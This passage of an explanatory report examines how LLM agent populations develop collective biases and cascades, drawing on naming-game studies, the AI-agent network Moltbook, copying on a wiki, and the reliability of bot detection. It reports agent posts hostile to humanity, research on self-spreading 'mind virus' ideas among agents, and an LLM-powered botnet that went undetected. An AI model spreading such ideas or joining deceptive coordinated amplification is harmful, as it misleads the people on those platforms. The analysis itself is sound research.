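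The difference comes from a correlation of only 0.023 between two agents' decisions to reshare in the second population. Agents can therefore look almost independent when tested in pairs and still spread nearly a tenth of all posts across the network. The reshare rate above which a post can take off depends on how many agents each reshare reaches. It is 5% when each reshare reaches 20 agents and 1% when it reaches 100.

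Real agents also respond to how many others have shared a post, which can add to the effect of a shared bias. A post that agents favour gets an early lead, and agents that copy others then extend it. Baumann and Starnini tested four posts with agents that all ran on one model. On networks where each agent had five contacts, the post that was hardest to spread needed 3.5 times as many initial sharers as the easiest.

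### What might the favoured posts be?

*LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) compared the posts that models from several providers recommended with those they did not. Under a neutral prompt, news and social concerns were 27.6 percentage points more common among the recommended posts. The models also generally preferred longer, more negative and more opinionated posts, and this pattern was broadly the same across providers.

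On average, a single feature of a post explained between 0.3% and 1.1% of the variation in what the models recommended, depending on the prompt. These shares are small, but the preference in the made-up example was also weak by this measure: whether a post belonged to the favoured tenth explained only 2.3% of the variation in agents' decisions. When the prompt asked for controversial posts, topic alone explained 11% of the variation in recommendations. Recommending a post to others is not the same as resharing it, so these figures show only that a preference as strong as the one in the example is plausible.

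Other preferences may depend on the task. In *Learning dynamics from online-offline systems of LLM agents* (2026), networks of agents shared news of peaceful events more readily than news of violent ones, which doesn't fit a general preference for negative news. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that the name of a news outlet strongly affected which articles models selected. Most models preferred left-leaning and centrist outlets, and telling them to avoid bias did little to change this. Many agents might therefore accept the same false story if it carries a trusted outlet's name.

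### When shared judgement helps

Agents can also share good judgement, which stops false posts wherever they appear. Suppose each agent recognises nine out of ten false posts and reshares 60% of those it believes, and each reshare again reaches 20 agents. If the agents miss different posts, a tenth of them will believe any given false post. Each agent then has a 6% chance of resharing it, so R is 1.2 and about a third of false posts take off.

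If all the agents are fooled by the same false posts, nine out of ten false posts get no further reshares. R is 12 for the remaining tenth, and nearly all of those spread. Shared judgement has cut the proportion of false posts that spread from a third to a tenth, although every agent believes the ones that do. Correlation therefore tends to help false posts spread when their average R is below 1 and to limit their spread when it is above 1.

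### As many signals as there are models

In the sequential model of 1992, each agent receives its own private signal. If all copies of an AI model receive the same signal, a population has only as many signals as AI models. Suppose these signals are independent and each is right 70% of the time. With agents split equally among three AI models, a majority vote is wrong 22% of the time; with nine, it is wrong 10% of the time. If one AI model runs 70% of the agents, its signal alone determines the result of every vote.

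Agents that decide in turn lose less accuracy from having the same signal, because a cascade uses very few signals anyway. Running them all on one model raises the crowd's error rate only from 25% to 30%.

Shared biases also make a crowd's mistakes harder to correct, which is the larger problem. A weak fact-check can break an ordinary cascade because some agents have unfavourable signals of their own. When every agent has the same favourable signal, the fact-check must be right more than 70% of the time to outweigh it. If it is, every agent changes its mind at once.

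Agents may also fail to notice that others are copies of the same model. Suppose Ann and Bob run on the same model and both share a post, while Carol runs on a different model and has an unfavourable signal. Ann's and Bob's shares reflect only one favourable signal, which Carol's signal cancels out, so she should think the post 50% likely to be good. If she takes Ann and Bob for independent judges, she will put the probability at 57% and share the post.

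### Is collective bias just individual bias enlarged?

In the cases described so far, knowing every agent's biases would be enough to predict the crowd's. Experiments with naming games suggest that this prediction is harder when agents react to one another. In a naming game, agents meet in random pairs, each picks a word without knowing the other's choice, and both score points if the words match.

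Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had groups of 24 agents play this game with letters instead of words. All the agents in a group ran on the same model. Each agent gained 100 points for a match, lost 50 for a mismatch and could see its last five encounters. The prompt didn't mention that there was a group, but each group still settled on a single letter.

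When the choice was between Q and M, agents with no history picked each about half the time. The groups were much less even-handed, as these counts from the supplement to the study's 2024 preprint show:

| Model | First choices that were M | Groups that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

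None of the first-choice figures differs significantly from 50%. The result for Claude could also be chance, since 40 flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 8% of the time.

Ashery and colleagues traced the bias in Llama 3.1 to the agents' third choice. After one encounter, agents almost always kept their letter if it had matched and switched if it had not, and M was still no more popular than Q. After two encounters, M's share rose to 56%. Agents that had failed to match with M and then with Q chose M next 85% of the time, but those that had failed with Q and then with M chose Q only 45% of the time. Once M was slightly more common, agents met and matched with it more often, until everyone used it.

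In a sense, then, individual agents were biased in how they reacted to a history, though not in their first choice. Testing single agents on many histories could reveal this bias. Two words and a memory of five encounters allow 1,365 possible histories.

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) objected that the models may have learned about such games in training. They described the game to 14 models, and most recognised it as a coordination game and knew that the best move after a match was to repeat it. Ashery and colleagues answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that an agent can't work out from this knowledge which letter should win. The objection casts doubt on whether the agents invented the idea of settling on one letter, but it doesn't explain why they settled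 on M.

The bias also affected how easily a few stubborn agents could overturn a consensus. In a group of 48 Llama 3 agents, one agent that always said M could convert a group that had settled on Q, but it took six that always said Q to convert a group that had settled on M. With Llama 2, overturning the consensus took 11 agents out of 24 in one direction and 16 in the other. If resharing works similarly, someone running fake accounts would need fewer of them to promote a post that agents already lean towards.

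### Bias that depends on the size of the group

Flint, Aiello and colleagues repeated the game with 11 pairs of socially loaded words and four models in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026, first posted in October 2025). They recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history, then used these probabilities in simulations. Quadir reports that the groups ranged from two agents to a million.

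Interaction changed individual preferences in three ways. It amplified some of them, created a collective preference where individual agents had none, and reversed others. These examples show how much the effect depended on the model, the words and the number of agents:

| Model | Words | Agents alone | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | White, African | No preference | "African" won 60% of runs with 3 agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and all with 1,000 |
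| Llama 3.1 70B | straight, gay | Preferred "straight" | Favoured "gay" from 6 agents upwards |
| QwQ-32B | Black, White | No preference | Either word could win until groups reached about 10,000 agents |

Models with nearly the same individual preferences could also favour different words in groups. When choosing between "her" and "his", QwQ-32B and Phi-4 groups favoured "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups favoured "his". At 24 agents, GPT-4o groups had only mild collective biases, but Llama groups almost always chose the same word from each pair.

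In small groups, a few lucky early matches can decide which word wins. In large groups this luck averages out, so even a slight bias towards one word decides the outcome every time. The same averaging makes a large crowd of independent judges accurate, but here it makes a biased group's choice predictable. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) found that when agents adapt more strongly to each encounter, chance has more influence and the same weak bias has less.

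These simulations let any agent meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) used the same recorded probabilities but gave most agents only a few fixed contacts. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word usually won on every network. The two exceptions both involved GPT-4o. In one, "she" beat "he" in at least 95% of runs when any agent could meet any other, but when each agent had four fixed contacts, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents and all runs with 100,000.

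A population that mixes different models might end up with the bias of one model rather than a balance of their biases. In *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026), which mixed models from seven families, the stronger model's preferred word became dominant. Stronger models stuck more firmly to whichever word was most common in their memory.

### What naming games show about resharing

Naming games differ from resharing in ways that probably exaggerate collective bias. In the games, agents earn points for agreeing, neither word is better, and choosing one means rejecting the other. An agent on a social network can reshare two competing posts or neither, and may be able to check whether a post is true. The games therefore can't predict how much collective bias a platform would have, or which posts would benefit. They most closely resemble resharing when an agent's instructions reward engagement, because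 the agent then gains by sharing what others will approve of.

Naming-game experiments show that a model can look unbiased when tested alone and still produce a biased group, and that a test with ten agents may miss what happens with 1,000. There is some evidence of this outside naming games. *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026) tested many ways of organising groups of agents on a discrimination benchmark and found that the groups amplified bias even when individual agents showed little.

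In Baumann and Starnini's measurements, agents with one sharer among three contacts were slightly more likely to reshare the police post than the post about limiting migration, yet the migration post needed the smaller seed on the network with hubs. The posts agents are most likely to reshare after seeing one share are therefore not always the ones that spread most easily.

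## What happened when AI agents had a social network to themselves?

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026, and Meta bought it in March. Agents post in communities called submolts, reply to posts and vote them up or down, much as people do on Reddit. A post spreads mainly by appearing in a feed that any agent can read, and votes can move it up that feed. Models in which posts pass from contact to contact therefore describe Moltbook only loosely.

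*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 184,909 agents, from the launch to October 6. The number of weekly active agents peaked at about 124,000 soon after the launch and has since fallen more than tenfold. The site still gets roughly 10,000 new posts a day, but only a few tens of agents post or comment for the first time each day.

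Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million registered agents, but the security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled them, an average of 88 each. The site's database was also unprotected at first, so a person could post as any agent.

The agents run on OpenClaw, a free program that keeps an agent working on its owner's computer. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how they take part in Moltbook. The owner installs a set of instructions from the site, which tells the agent to download a checklist regularly and follow it. The agent looks at the feed, may comment or post, and then stops until the next check-in. Owners add their own instructions and a personality for the agent, but every agent keeps rereading the same checklist, whatever model it uses.

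### Popularity that looks human

Most posts on Moltbook get little attention, while a few get very long discussions. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia fitted a power law to posts with at least 100 comments and found an exponent of 2.22, which means that a discussion ten times as long is about 17 times as rare. Earlier research on Reddit found exponents of 1.7 to 1.9, which would make a discussion ten times as long five to eight times as rare. A pure power law fits well only for Moltbook's launch period. Over all eight months, a curve that predicts fewer extremely long discussions fits better.

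Discussion of a post also grows more slowly as the post ages. Its growth rate is roughly inversely proportional to the post's age, as on Twitter.

Upvotes follow Reddit's pattern less closely. On Reddit, a discussion with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it has only about six times as many. Zerhoudi and colleagues note that commenting was part of the checklist from early on, while upvoting became an explicit step only around March 1, which could explain why upvotes are scarce. But according to De Marzo and colleagues, a general reluctance to upvote would reduce upvotes on short and long discussions by the same proportion, so a discussion with ten times the comments would still have ten times the upvotes. They also ruled out downvotes, the author's standing and contentious topics as causes. The pattern has lasted well beyond March, and nobody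 has explained it.

De Marzo and colleagues attribute the similarities with human platforms to agents following majorities and preferring popular content. But agents could produce the same patterns without considering popularity. If the feed puts high-scoring posts first and agents comment on whatever they see first, popular posts will get more comments even if no agent looks at a score. Agents with the same tastes would also comment on the same posts. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, half of the first comments came within 55 seconds of the post, when there were few votes to follow.

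De Marzo and colleagues excluded 33,578 posts that bots had flooded with spam. These were under 1% of posts but held about half of the comments the researchers had stored.

### Ten thousand shared phrases

In *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, Yee and Koh (2026) looked directly for cascades in data on 90,704 agents from the site's first three weeks. They searched for sequences of two to five words that at least two agents had used. They treated the earliest post containing a sequence as the start of a cascade and every later post containing it as an adoption. They found 10,323 cascades, whose sizes followed a power law with an exponent of 2.57. Cascades above a given size were therefore about 37 times as common as cascades above ten times that size.

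The method doesn't show that a later agent had read an earlier post, so these are neither information cascades nor resharing cascades. A sequence can be as short as two words, and many agents would write a common pair of words without copying it. The cascades contain 8.6 million adoptions, about three for every post, comment or other interaction in the data, so many posts must belong to several cascades.

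In the site's first days, about 17% of posts contained phrases such as "my human", which agents used for their owners. This wording had an obvious common origin in Moltbook's instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had "helped your human with today". The method would still record the first agent to write "my human" as the source and thousands of others as its followers.

Yee and Koh also found that, in their main model, the odds that an agent uses a phrase rise with each exposure, but by less each time. The probability follows a different pattern if the model used plain counts of exposures. It is 0.8% with no exposures, 3% after five, 9% after ten and 22% after 20, and soon afterwards it starts to fall. Each exposure adds more to the probability than the last until about the twelfth, so over that range the curve looks more like a contagion that needs reinforcement.

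Their second model gave the opposite result, with each additional exposure associated with a 47% lower rate of adoption. This may be a selection effect. Agents inclined to use a phrase tend to use it early, so those that have seen it many times without using it are the least inclined to. The archive also doesn't record what each agent read, so the researchers had to infer exposure.

### Three agents with the same idea

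Suppose agents A, B and C all post on the same morning that agents should keep diaries, because they forget everything between sessions. B and C may have copied A's post. But all three may run on a model that tends to produce this idea when it has nothing else to write about. Or they may have just downloaded the same checklist, which suggests writing about memory, or belong to one owner who told them all to post it.

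| Explanation | Would C have posted the idea without seeing A's post? | Which other agents are likely to post it? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | No | Those that saw it, on any model |
| Common model | Yes | Those on the same model |
| Common prompt | Yes | Those with the same checklist, on any model |
| Common owner | Yes | The owner's other agents |

The order of the posts doesn't show whether agents copied each other, because one agent would post first even if none of them did. Suppose the site adds the suggestion to its checklist, and 1,000 agents download the checklist at random times over the next half-hour. If one in 20 acts on the suggestion, 50 posts about diaries will appear, one every 36 seconds on average. This would look like an idea spreading from agent to agent, and Yee and Koh's method would count the posts as one cascade if they shared a phrase.

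Several causes can also operate at once. An agent may copy an idea more readily because its model already favours it.

### Do agents change after contact with others?

If agents influence one another, an agent's posts should change after it sees other agents' posts or gets feedback on its earlier ones. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested for both effects.

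To test whether agents responded to feedback, they divided each agent's history into blocks of posts, for example ten at a time, and checked whether each block was closer in meaning to the best-scoring 30% of the previous block than to the worst-scoring 30%. The blocks were no closer to the best-scoring posts, and the results looked the same when they shuffled the scores at random, which removed any real link between a post and its votes.

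Researchers tested whether commenting on another agent's post changed what an agent wrote afterward. They compared the other agent's post with posts the commenting agent had written before and after the comment, for example 20 on each side. The later posts were no more similar to the other agent's post than the earlier ones. The result was much the same for random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on.

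The feedback test may have had little to detect. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 54% of posts got no upvotes, so the best and worst posts in a block of ten may often have had nearly the same score. The checklist also didn't include looking for responses to an agent's own posts until around March 1, after Li and colleagues had finished. Their contact test is stronger, since an agent has usually read a post it comments on. But it measures lasting changes in subject and style, so it could miss an agent upvoting what others upvote or repeating a claim once.

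*MoltNet* (2026) found more signs of influence in a month of data on 148,000 agents. Agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, and their later posts moved away from the personas in their profiles. Threads with hostile early posts had more conflict in later replies, although agents tended to drop out of arguments rather than escalate them. Some of these patterns could arise without influence. An agent in a busy spell will post more and collect more upvotes, and a provocative subject can draw hostile replies from agents that haven't read each other's replies.

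### Changes that started with a file

Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of Moltbook's instructions to find six changes during its first 40 days, then compared activity before and after each. A limit on comments, introduced on January 31, had no visible effect. The table shows the others.

| Date | Change | Activity before and after |
|---|---|---|
| February 5 | Check-ins every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Posts with any comments: 90% to 32% |
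| February 8 | Limits on an agent's first 24 hours | First-day actions per new agent: 33 to 4 |
| February 14 | Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Such posts there per day: 24,055 to 4,167 |
| February 25 | Puzzle to solve before a post appears; looser advice on following | Posts per day: 12,176 to 31,629 |
| About March 1 | New checklist, including advice not to post merely because time has passed | Posts per day: 33,868 to 17,616 |

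Thousands of agents changed their behaviour together, which could have happened without any agent influencing another. The instructions probably also explain why 63% of all posts went to a single community, "general", because every example of how to post in all the archived copies of the instructions used that community.

The comparisons have no control group, because every agent got the new instructions. The evidence is strongest for the limits on new agents, since the affected group is clear and the drop was large. The March result is weaker because posting had more than doubled the week before, and part of the fall may have been the end of that surge.

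Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents obey hard limits but ignore advice until it becomes a step in the checklist. Even then, the effect could be small. After the new checklist included an instruction for agents to upvote whatever they enjoyed, the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%.

They attribute the habits that persisted through all six changes, such as flattery and a uniform vocabulary, to the underlying models. Those habits could also come from unchanged parts of the instructions or from the default personality that OpenClaw supplies.

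### Who started the viral episodes?

Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents claimed to be conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and declared hostility to humanity. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to work out whether people had prompted these posts. Li reasoned that an agent acting on its own should post at fairly regular intervals, while an owner who steps in will disturb the rhythm. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap, and treated a result below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15% scored below 0.5 and 55% scored above 1.

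Li then found the first account to post about each of six viral subjects. None was in the autonomous group. Three of the subjects (consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion) began with irregular accounts. Li attributed a fourth, hostility to humanity, to people mainly because it became one-seventh as common after a shutdown that forced owners to reconnect their agents. The site's instructions had suggested the fifth, "my human" posts. The evidence on the sixth, secret languages, was mixed.

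The timing test can misclassify an autonomous agent as one that a person is prompting. If an agent checks in on a fixed schedule but posts at random on a fraction p of its visits, it scores √(1 − p). To score below 0.5, it must post on more than three-quarters of its visits. The schedule also changed on February 5, in the middle of Li's two weeks of data. An agent that posted at every check-in, for a week on the old schedule and five days on the new one, would score about 1.2 and count as human-influenced.

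Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active long-lasting agents, and took it as a sign of automation because the agents acted in bursts faster than a person could manage. (They counted comments as well as posts, while Li's test used only posts.)

Li checked the method mainly against the 44-hour shutdown. Irregular accounts should have returned first, because their owners were paying attention, and Li reports that they made up 88% of the accounts posting in the first six hours afterward. But Li writes elsewhere in the paper that regular agents resumed before people did, so the shutdown doesn't clearly support the method.

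Other evidence also suggests that people were involved. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group, traced several widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that didn't exist. Li also found that four accounts had written 32% of all comments, nearly all of them on February 5. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests a script.

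Knowing who started a subject doesn't explain why others took it up. A person may have written the first post about Crustafarianism, and agents may then have copied it. About 91% of the material on the six subjects was in top-level posts rather than replies, so the subjects didn't spread mainly through conversation. Agents could have picked them up from the feed, or many owners could have separately asked their agents to post about them.

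### A search for ideas that spread themselves

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for a stricter form of contagion, in which an agent that accepts an idea also tries to spread it. They found several attempts at this on Moltbook, but no evidence that any had been very successful.

They also built a small imitation of the site. Their method had earlier produced ideas that spread from agent to agent through direct messages, but here it produced none that spread through posts alone. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and other posts diluted the idea. In branching-process terms, too few agents picked up each repost for the reproduction number to reach 1.

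An agent can repeat a false claim it has read without wanting to spread it, so the failure of self-spreading ideas is weak evidence against ordinary cascades.

### A record of what agents could see

The clearest evidence of copying outside a laboratory comes from a wiki rather than a social network. In June 2026, AI agents taking a timed test found they could edit a small public wiki and began leaving notes there to help one another. Each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards. Agents could find others' notes only on the page they were on or through a list of recent edits. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) could therefore reconstruct what each of 1,201 accounts had been able to see before it wrote.

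Agents chose pages roughly in proportion to their share of the recent-edits list, so a page with a fifth of the last 100 entries had about a one-in-five chance of being the next agent's choice. Recent visibility mattered far more than the number of past authors. Among pages with similar numbers of past authors, those with ten recent entries were about eight times as likely to attract the next agent as those with one. Having a few past authors roughly doubled a page's chance when visibility was similar, and having more made no further difference.

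Wording followed a similar rule. The researchers took 17 cases in which agents used two competing forms, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of the test. If ρ is the share of form A on the page, the chance that the next agent writes A is

P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)ρ

where μ_A is the chance of writing A when the page shows only B, and μ_B is the reverse. These two numbers measure the agents' own habits, and the rest is copying. Together they averaged 0.28 for habits of typing such as capital letters, but only 0.09 for names that agents had invented on the wiki.

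Suppose each group of agents sees only what the previous group wrote, and an early accident pushes the mix of forms away from its usual balance. Each group then keeps 72% of the deviation for typing habits and 91% for invented names. After ten groups, about 4% of the deviation remains for typing habits and 39% for invented names. The effect of an early accident therefore lasts much longer when agents have no habit to fall back on.

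Wording was more consistent within pages than between them. A shared model can't easily explain this, because it would lead agents to write the same way on every page. When the page favoured one form and recent edits elsewhere favoured the other, agents followed the page 72% of the time.

The case is weaker for the names that agents gave themselves. These names also matched the ones the agents could see, but some, such as "OECD", referred to the source of the test questions, so agents with the same task could have chosen them independently. Tasks also differed between pages, which may account for some differences in wording.

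The agents on the wiki copied choices in proportion to how often they saw them, whereas agents in the laboratory experiments exaggerated a majority. The choices were also mostly conventions with no right answer. The wiki therefore shows strong copying, but it doesn't show agents setting aside good evidence to follow a crowd, as an information cascade requires.

### What records would separate the explanations?

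Researchers can't use Moltbook's public data to reconstruct what each agent saw, which is what made the wiki so useful. With a log of the posts in every agent's feed at each check-in, they could compare agents that had seen a post with similar agents that hadn't. They would also need to know each agent's model, owner and current instructions. Only 1.5% of agents name their model in their profiles, and 89% of those name Claude, but that share may not hold for the other agents.

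Chirper.ai, an older social network for AI agents, had about 65,000 members. According to Li and colleagues, these agents ran on preset models and had no memory of their own. The operator should therefore be able to tell which model wrote each post, although that alone would not show which posts the agent had read. Without memories, an agent could be influenced only by what was in front of it.

Even complete logs could be misleading, because a feed may show a post to the agents most likely to agree with it. A randomized experiment avoids this problem. In a 2013 study, Muchnik and colleagues added a single upvote to randomly chosen comments on a human news site, which raised the chance of a further upvote by 32%. Moltbook could add upvotes to randomly chosen posts, or show a post to a random half of the agents on each model. The difference between the two halves would measure the post's influence,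 and the behavior of the agents who didn't see it would measure what the agents had in common.

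## What does bot detection show about automated amplification among people?

Almost every account on Moltbook is supposed to be an agent, but on networks built for people, researchers must first work out which accounts are automated. Their mistakes carry over into their conclusions about influence. Much of the evidence comes from Twitter, now X, before language models could run an account. Bots then were simpler programs that posted links, retweeted and replied, and some accounts were partly automated and partly run by a person.

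People debating these bots often cite two studies from 2018. One found that bots were especially active in the first seconds of an unreliable article's spread. The other found that false news still spread further than true news after the researchers removed bots from their data.

### Two studies of Twitter

Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2018), in *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, tracked 389,569 articles from 120 websites that journalists and fact-checkers had listed as unreliable. They collected all 13.6 million public tweets that linked to these articles between May 2016 and March 2017, a period that included the US presidential election. To find bots, they used Botometer, a detector built at their own university that scores accounts from 0 to 1, and counted any account scoring above 0.5 as a bot.

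By this measure, 6% of a random sample of accounts that shared the articles were bots, but they posted 31% of the tweets. Among the most active accounts, 33% were bots. For the 1,000 most viral articles, bots were more common among accounts that shared within seconds of an article's first appearance than among those that shared later. Bots also tended to mention accounts with many followers. One account mentioned Donald Trump in 19 tweets, all linking to the same false claim about illegal votes.

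People did most of the retweeting, and they retweeted likely bots almost as often as they retweeted other people. Shao and colleagues then deleted accounts one by one from a network of 227,363 accounts, starting with those most likely to be bots. Deleting a small percentage of the accounts removed nearly all the links to unreliable articles.

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, reconstructed about 126,000 resharing cascades on Twitter from 2006 to 2017, involving about 3 million people. The cascades spread stories that six fact-checking organisations had judged true, false or mixed. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached 1,000 to 100,000. True stories also took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted, after allowing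 for differences between the accounts that posted them.

Vosoughi and colleagues removed the bots before this analysis. When they put the bots back, true and false news both spread faster, by roughly the same amount, and false news still spread faster than true news. The result held when they used a second detector, changed the detector's threshold, or removed every cascade a bot started, including people's retweets. They concluded that false news spreads further because people are more likely to share it.

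### How can both findings hold?

The studies measured different things. Suppose people share a false story 1,700 times and a true one 1,000 times, and bots then add half as many shares again to each, bringing the totals to 2,550 and 1,500. Bots now make up a third of all shares, but the false story still has 1.7 times as many as the true one, as it did without them. Bots can therefore add many shares to false news without being the reason it is shared more than true news.

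The samples were different too. Vosoughi and colleagues needed a verdict on each story, so their main sample contained only stories that a fact-checker had investigated. They got nearly identical results from a second sample of 13,240 cascades that no organisation had checked. Shao and colleagues judged websites instead of individual articles, most of which had no such verdict. They found that fewer than 15% of the articles in a sample could be verified.

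Deleting bots from a record also doesn't show what would have happened without them, because the human shares they prompted remain. Suppose a person posts a false story, ten bots retweet it within seconds, and 200 people then share it, some of them because it looked popular. Deleting the ten bots leaves all 200 human shares in place. Removing the cascades that bots started wouldn't help, because a person started this one. Shao and colleagues pointed out that Vosoughi and colleagues had not considered this indirect effect of bots, and wrote in a preprint of their study that the two sets of findings don't contradict each other.

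The method of Vosoughi and colleagues could understate what bots contribute, but deleting bots from the network, as Shao and colleagues did, could overstate it. Deleting a bot also deletes people's retweets of it, as though none of those people would have come across the article elsewhere.

Neither study shows that early bot shares cause later human ones. A program that posts every new article from a website will be among the first to share it, whether or not the article spreads widely. Shao and colleagues looked at early sharing only for the most viral articles, so they couldn't tell whether articles that spread little had fewer bots at the start. They also found that human tweets rose more than proportionally with bot tweets. Amplification would produce this pattern, but bots that pick out popular stories could produce a similar one. In Muchnik and colleagues' experiment on a news site,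 one random upvote made another more likely. This is better evidence that early support matters, though the experiment didn't involve bots.

Results from other debates vary. *Measuring user engagement with low credibility media sources* (2022) reviews studies in which bots disrupted or polarised a conversation and others in which they were clearly present but seemed to have little effect.

### How a detector decides

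To score an account, Botometer took up to 200 of its recent tweets and up to 100 recent tweets that mentioned it. It turned these into more than 1,000 features and compared them with those of tens of thousands of accounts already labelled as human or automated. Finally, it calibrated the scores.

Some bot detection features describe the account, such as its profile and the accounts it is connected to. Others describe its text, including parts of speech and emotions. A third group describes timing, which can be hard to interpret. Irregular posting on Moltbook, for example, has been interpreted in opposite ways.

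In tests, Botometer had an area under the curve of 94%, meaning that if a researcher picked one bot and one person at random, the bot would have the higher score 94% of the time. This figure doesn't measure how many people Botometer would wrongly flag at a given threshold. The test accounts also came from the same collections as the training accounts, so the result is weak evidence of how well Botometer detects new kinds of bot.

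Another approach is to look for groups of accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. Suppose two accounts each share 20 articles chosen at random from 10,000. The chance that they have exactly five in common is about one in 3.5 billion. But a million accounts form 500 billion pairs, so about 140 pairs would have five articles in common by luck. Real overlaps are much more frequent because people share popular articles and follow the same sources. A detector therefore has to allow for popularity, or it will flag ordinary fans and activists.

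AI agents make this harder, because a coordination detector could mistake strangers' personal assistants for a campaign if they run on the same model.

### Why half of the flagged accounts can be people

Among 10,000 accounts, 500 of them bots, a detector that catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 5% of people would flag 450 bots and 475 people. Slightly more than half of the flagged accounts would be human, because people outnumber bots 19 to 1.

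The same detector does much better where bots are common:

| True share of bots | Share of accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are people |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | 85% |
| 5% | 9.3% | 51% |
| 20% | 22.0% | 18% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 5% |

Someone who counts flagged accounts will therefore overestimate how many bots there are when bots are rare. If the error rates are known, there is a simple correction:

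true share of bots = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

Here the false positive rate is the share of people wrongly flagged, and the detection rate is the share of bots caught. In the study by Shao and colleagues, Botometer flagged 6% of the random sample. If it had the same error rates as in the example, only 1.2% of the accounts would really have been bots, and more than four in five of those flagged would have been people. The corrected share of bots would be 4.5% with a false positive rate of 2% and zero with a rate of 6%, so a small uncertainty about the detector's error rates can make an estimate of prevalence almost meaningless.

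The comparison between groups is more reliable. Botometer flagged 33% of the most active accounts, and correcting for the example's error rates still gives 33%, which would make the difference from the random sample larger than the published one. This assumes that the detector has the same error rates in both groups, which might not be true if very active people look automated. Shao and colleagues tested for this problem and found no correlation between an account's score and how much it posted.

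Detection errors could also help explain why people seemed to retweet bots almost as often as they retweeted other people, since many of the accounts flagged as bots may have been human. If so, removing the flagged accounts would also have less effect than removing actual bots.

A second check can greatly reduce the number of people wrongly flagged as bots. Suppose the 925 flagged accounts are run through another detector with the same error rates, and its errors are independent of the first detector's. It flags 405 bots and 24 people, so only about 6% of the accounts flagged twice are human. But if both detectors were trained on the same labelled accounts, they may misclassify the same people, in which case the second check adds little.

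### The dispute over Botometer

*The False Positive Problem of Automatic Bot Detection in Social Science Research* (Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, 2020) tested Botometer on 4,134 accounts already known to be human or automated. Over three months, an account's score could change enough to move it across the threshold for being classified as a bot, so a study's count of bots could depend on when the researchers ran Botometer. Botometer was also less precise for German accounts than for English ones. Even with cautious thresholds, it misclassified some people as bots and some bots as people.

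In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-Based Social Bot Studies* (2022), Gallwitz and Kreil inspected hundreds of accounts that published studies had counted as social bots and found none that fit the description. Most were plainly people using Twitter in ordinary ways. Gallwitz and Kreil concluded that studies relying on Botometer had investigated its false positives rather than bots.

Their criticism is strongest against studies that run a detector on a large population and report the share above a threshold. As the table shows, such a study can report many bots when there are almost none. Some bots may still have been present, because manual inspection has errors too, and an inspector can recognise a person with an obvious life outside Twitter more easily than a well-made fake.

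Several researchers, including two who had worked on Botometer, responded to the wider controversy in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023). They accepted that the field had biases and exaggerated results, but argued that some of its critics also relied on fallacies. Botometer's developers had always described its output as a score rather than a verdict. Shao and colleagues themselves warned that detectors make mistakes and even one wrongful suspension could raise fair concerns about censorship.

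Botometer can at best support comparisons between groups, when researchers have checked samples by hand and know the error rates for the language and period they are studying. The claim that bots shared disproportionately often is such a comparison, and it is more credible than any precise figure for how many bots Twitter had.

### Accounts that write with language models

Older detectors could look for repeated or clumsy text, but accounts that use language models don't need to repeat themselves, so text is now a weaker clue. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, found 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT. The leading detectors of AI-written text couldn't distinguish these accounts from human ones. Their connections were a better clue, because the accounts formed a dense cluster and replied to and retweeted one another.

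Detectors can also do well in a test and then fail on posts from an unfamiliar model. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, used a range of models to generate 505,159 social media posts on 11 controversial topics. Detectors could identify the posts when their developers had access to the model that wrote them. Without that access, which is the more realistic case, the detectors' performance dropped sharply. People also struggled in a separate test. An accuracy figure is therefore of little use unless the detector was tested on models its developers did not have access to.

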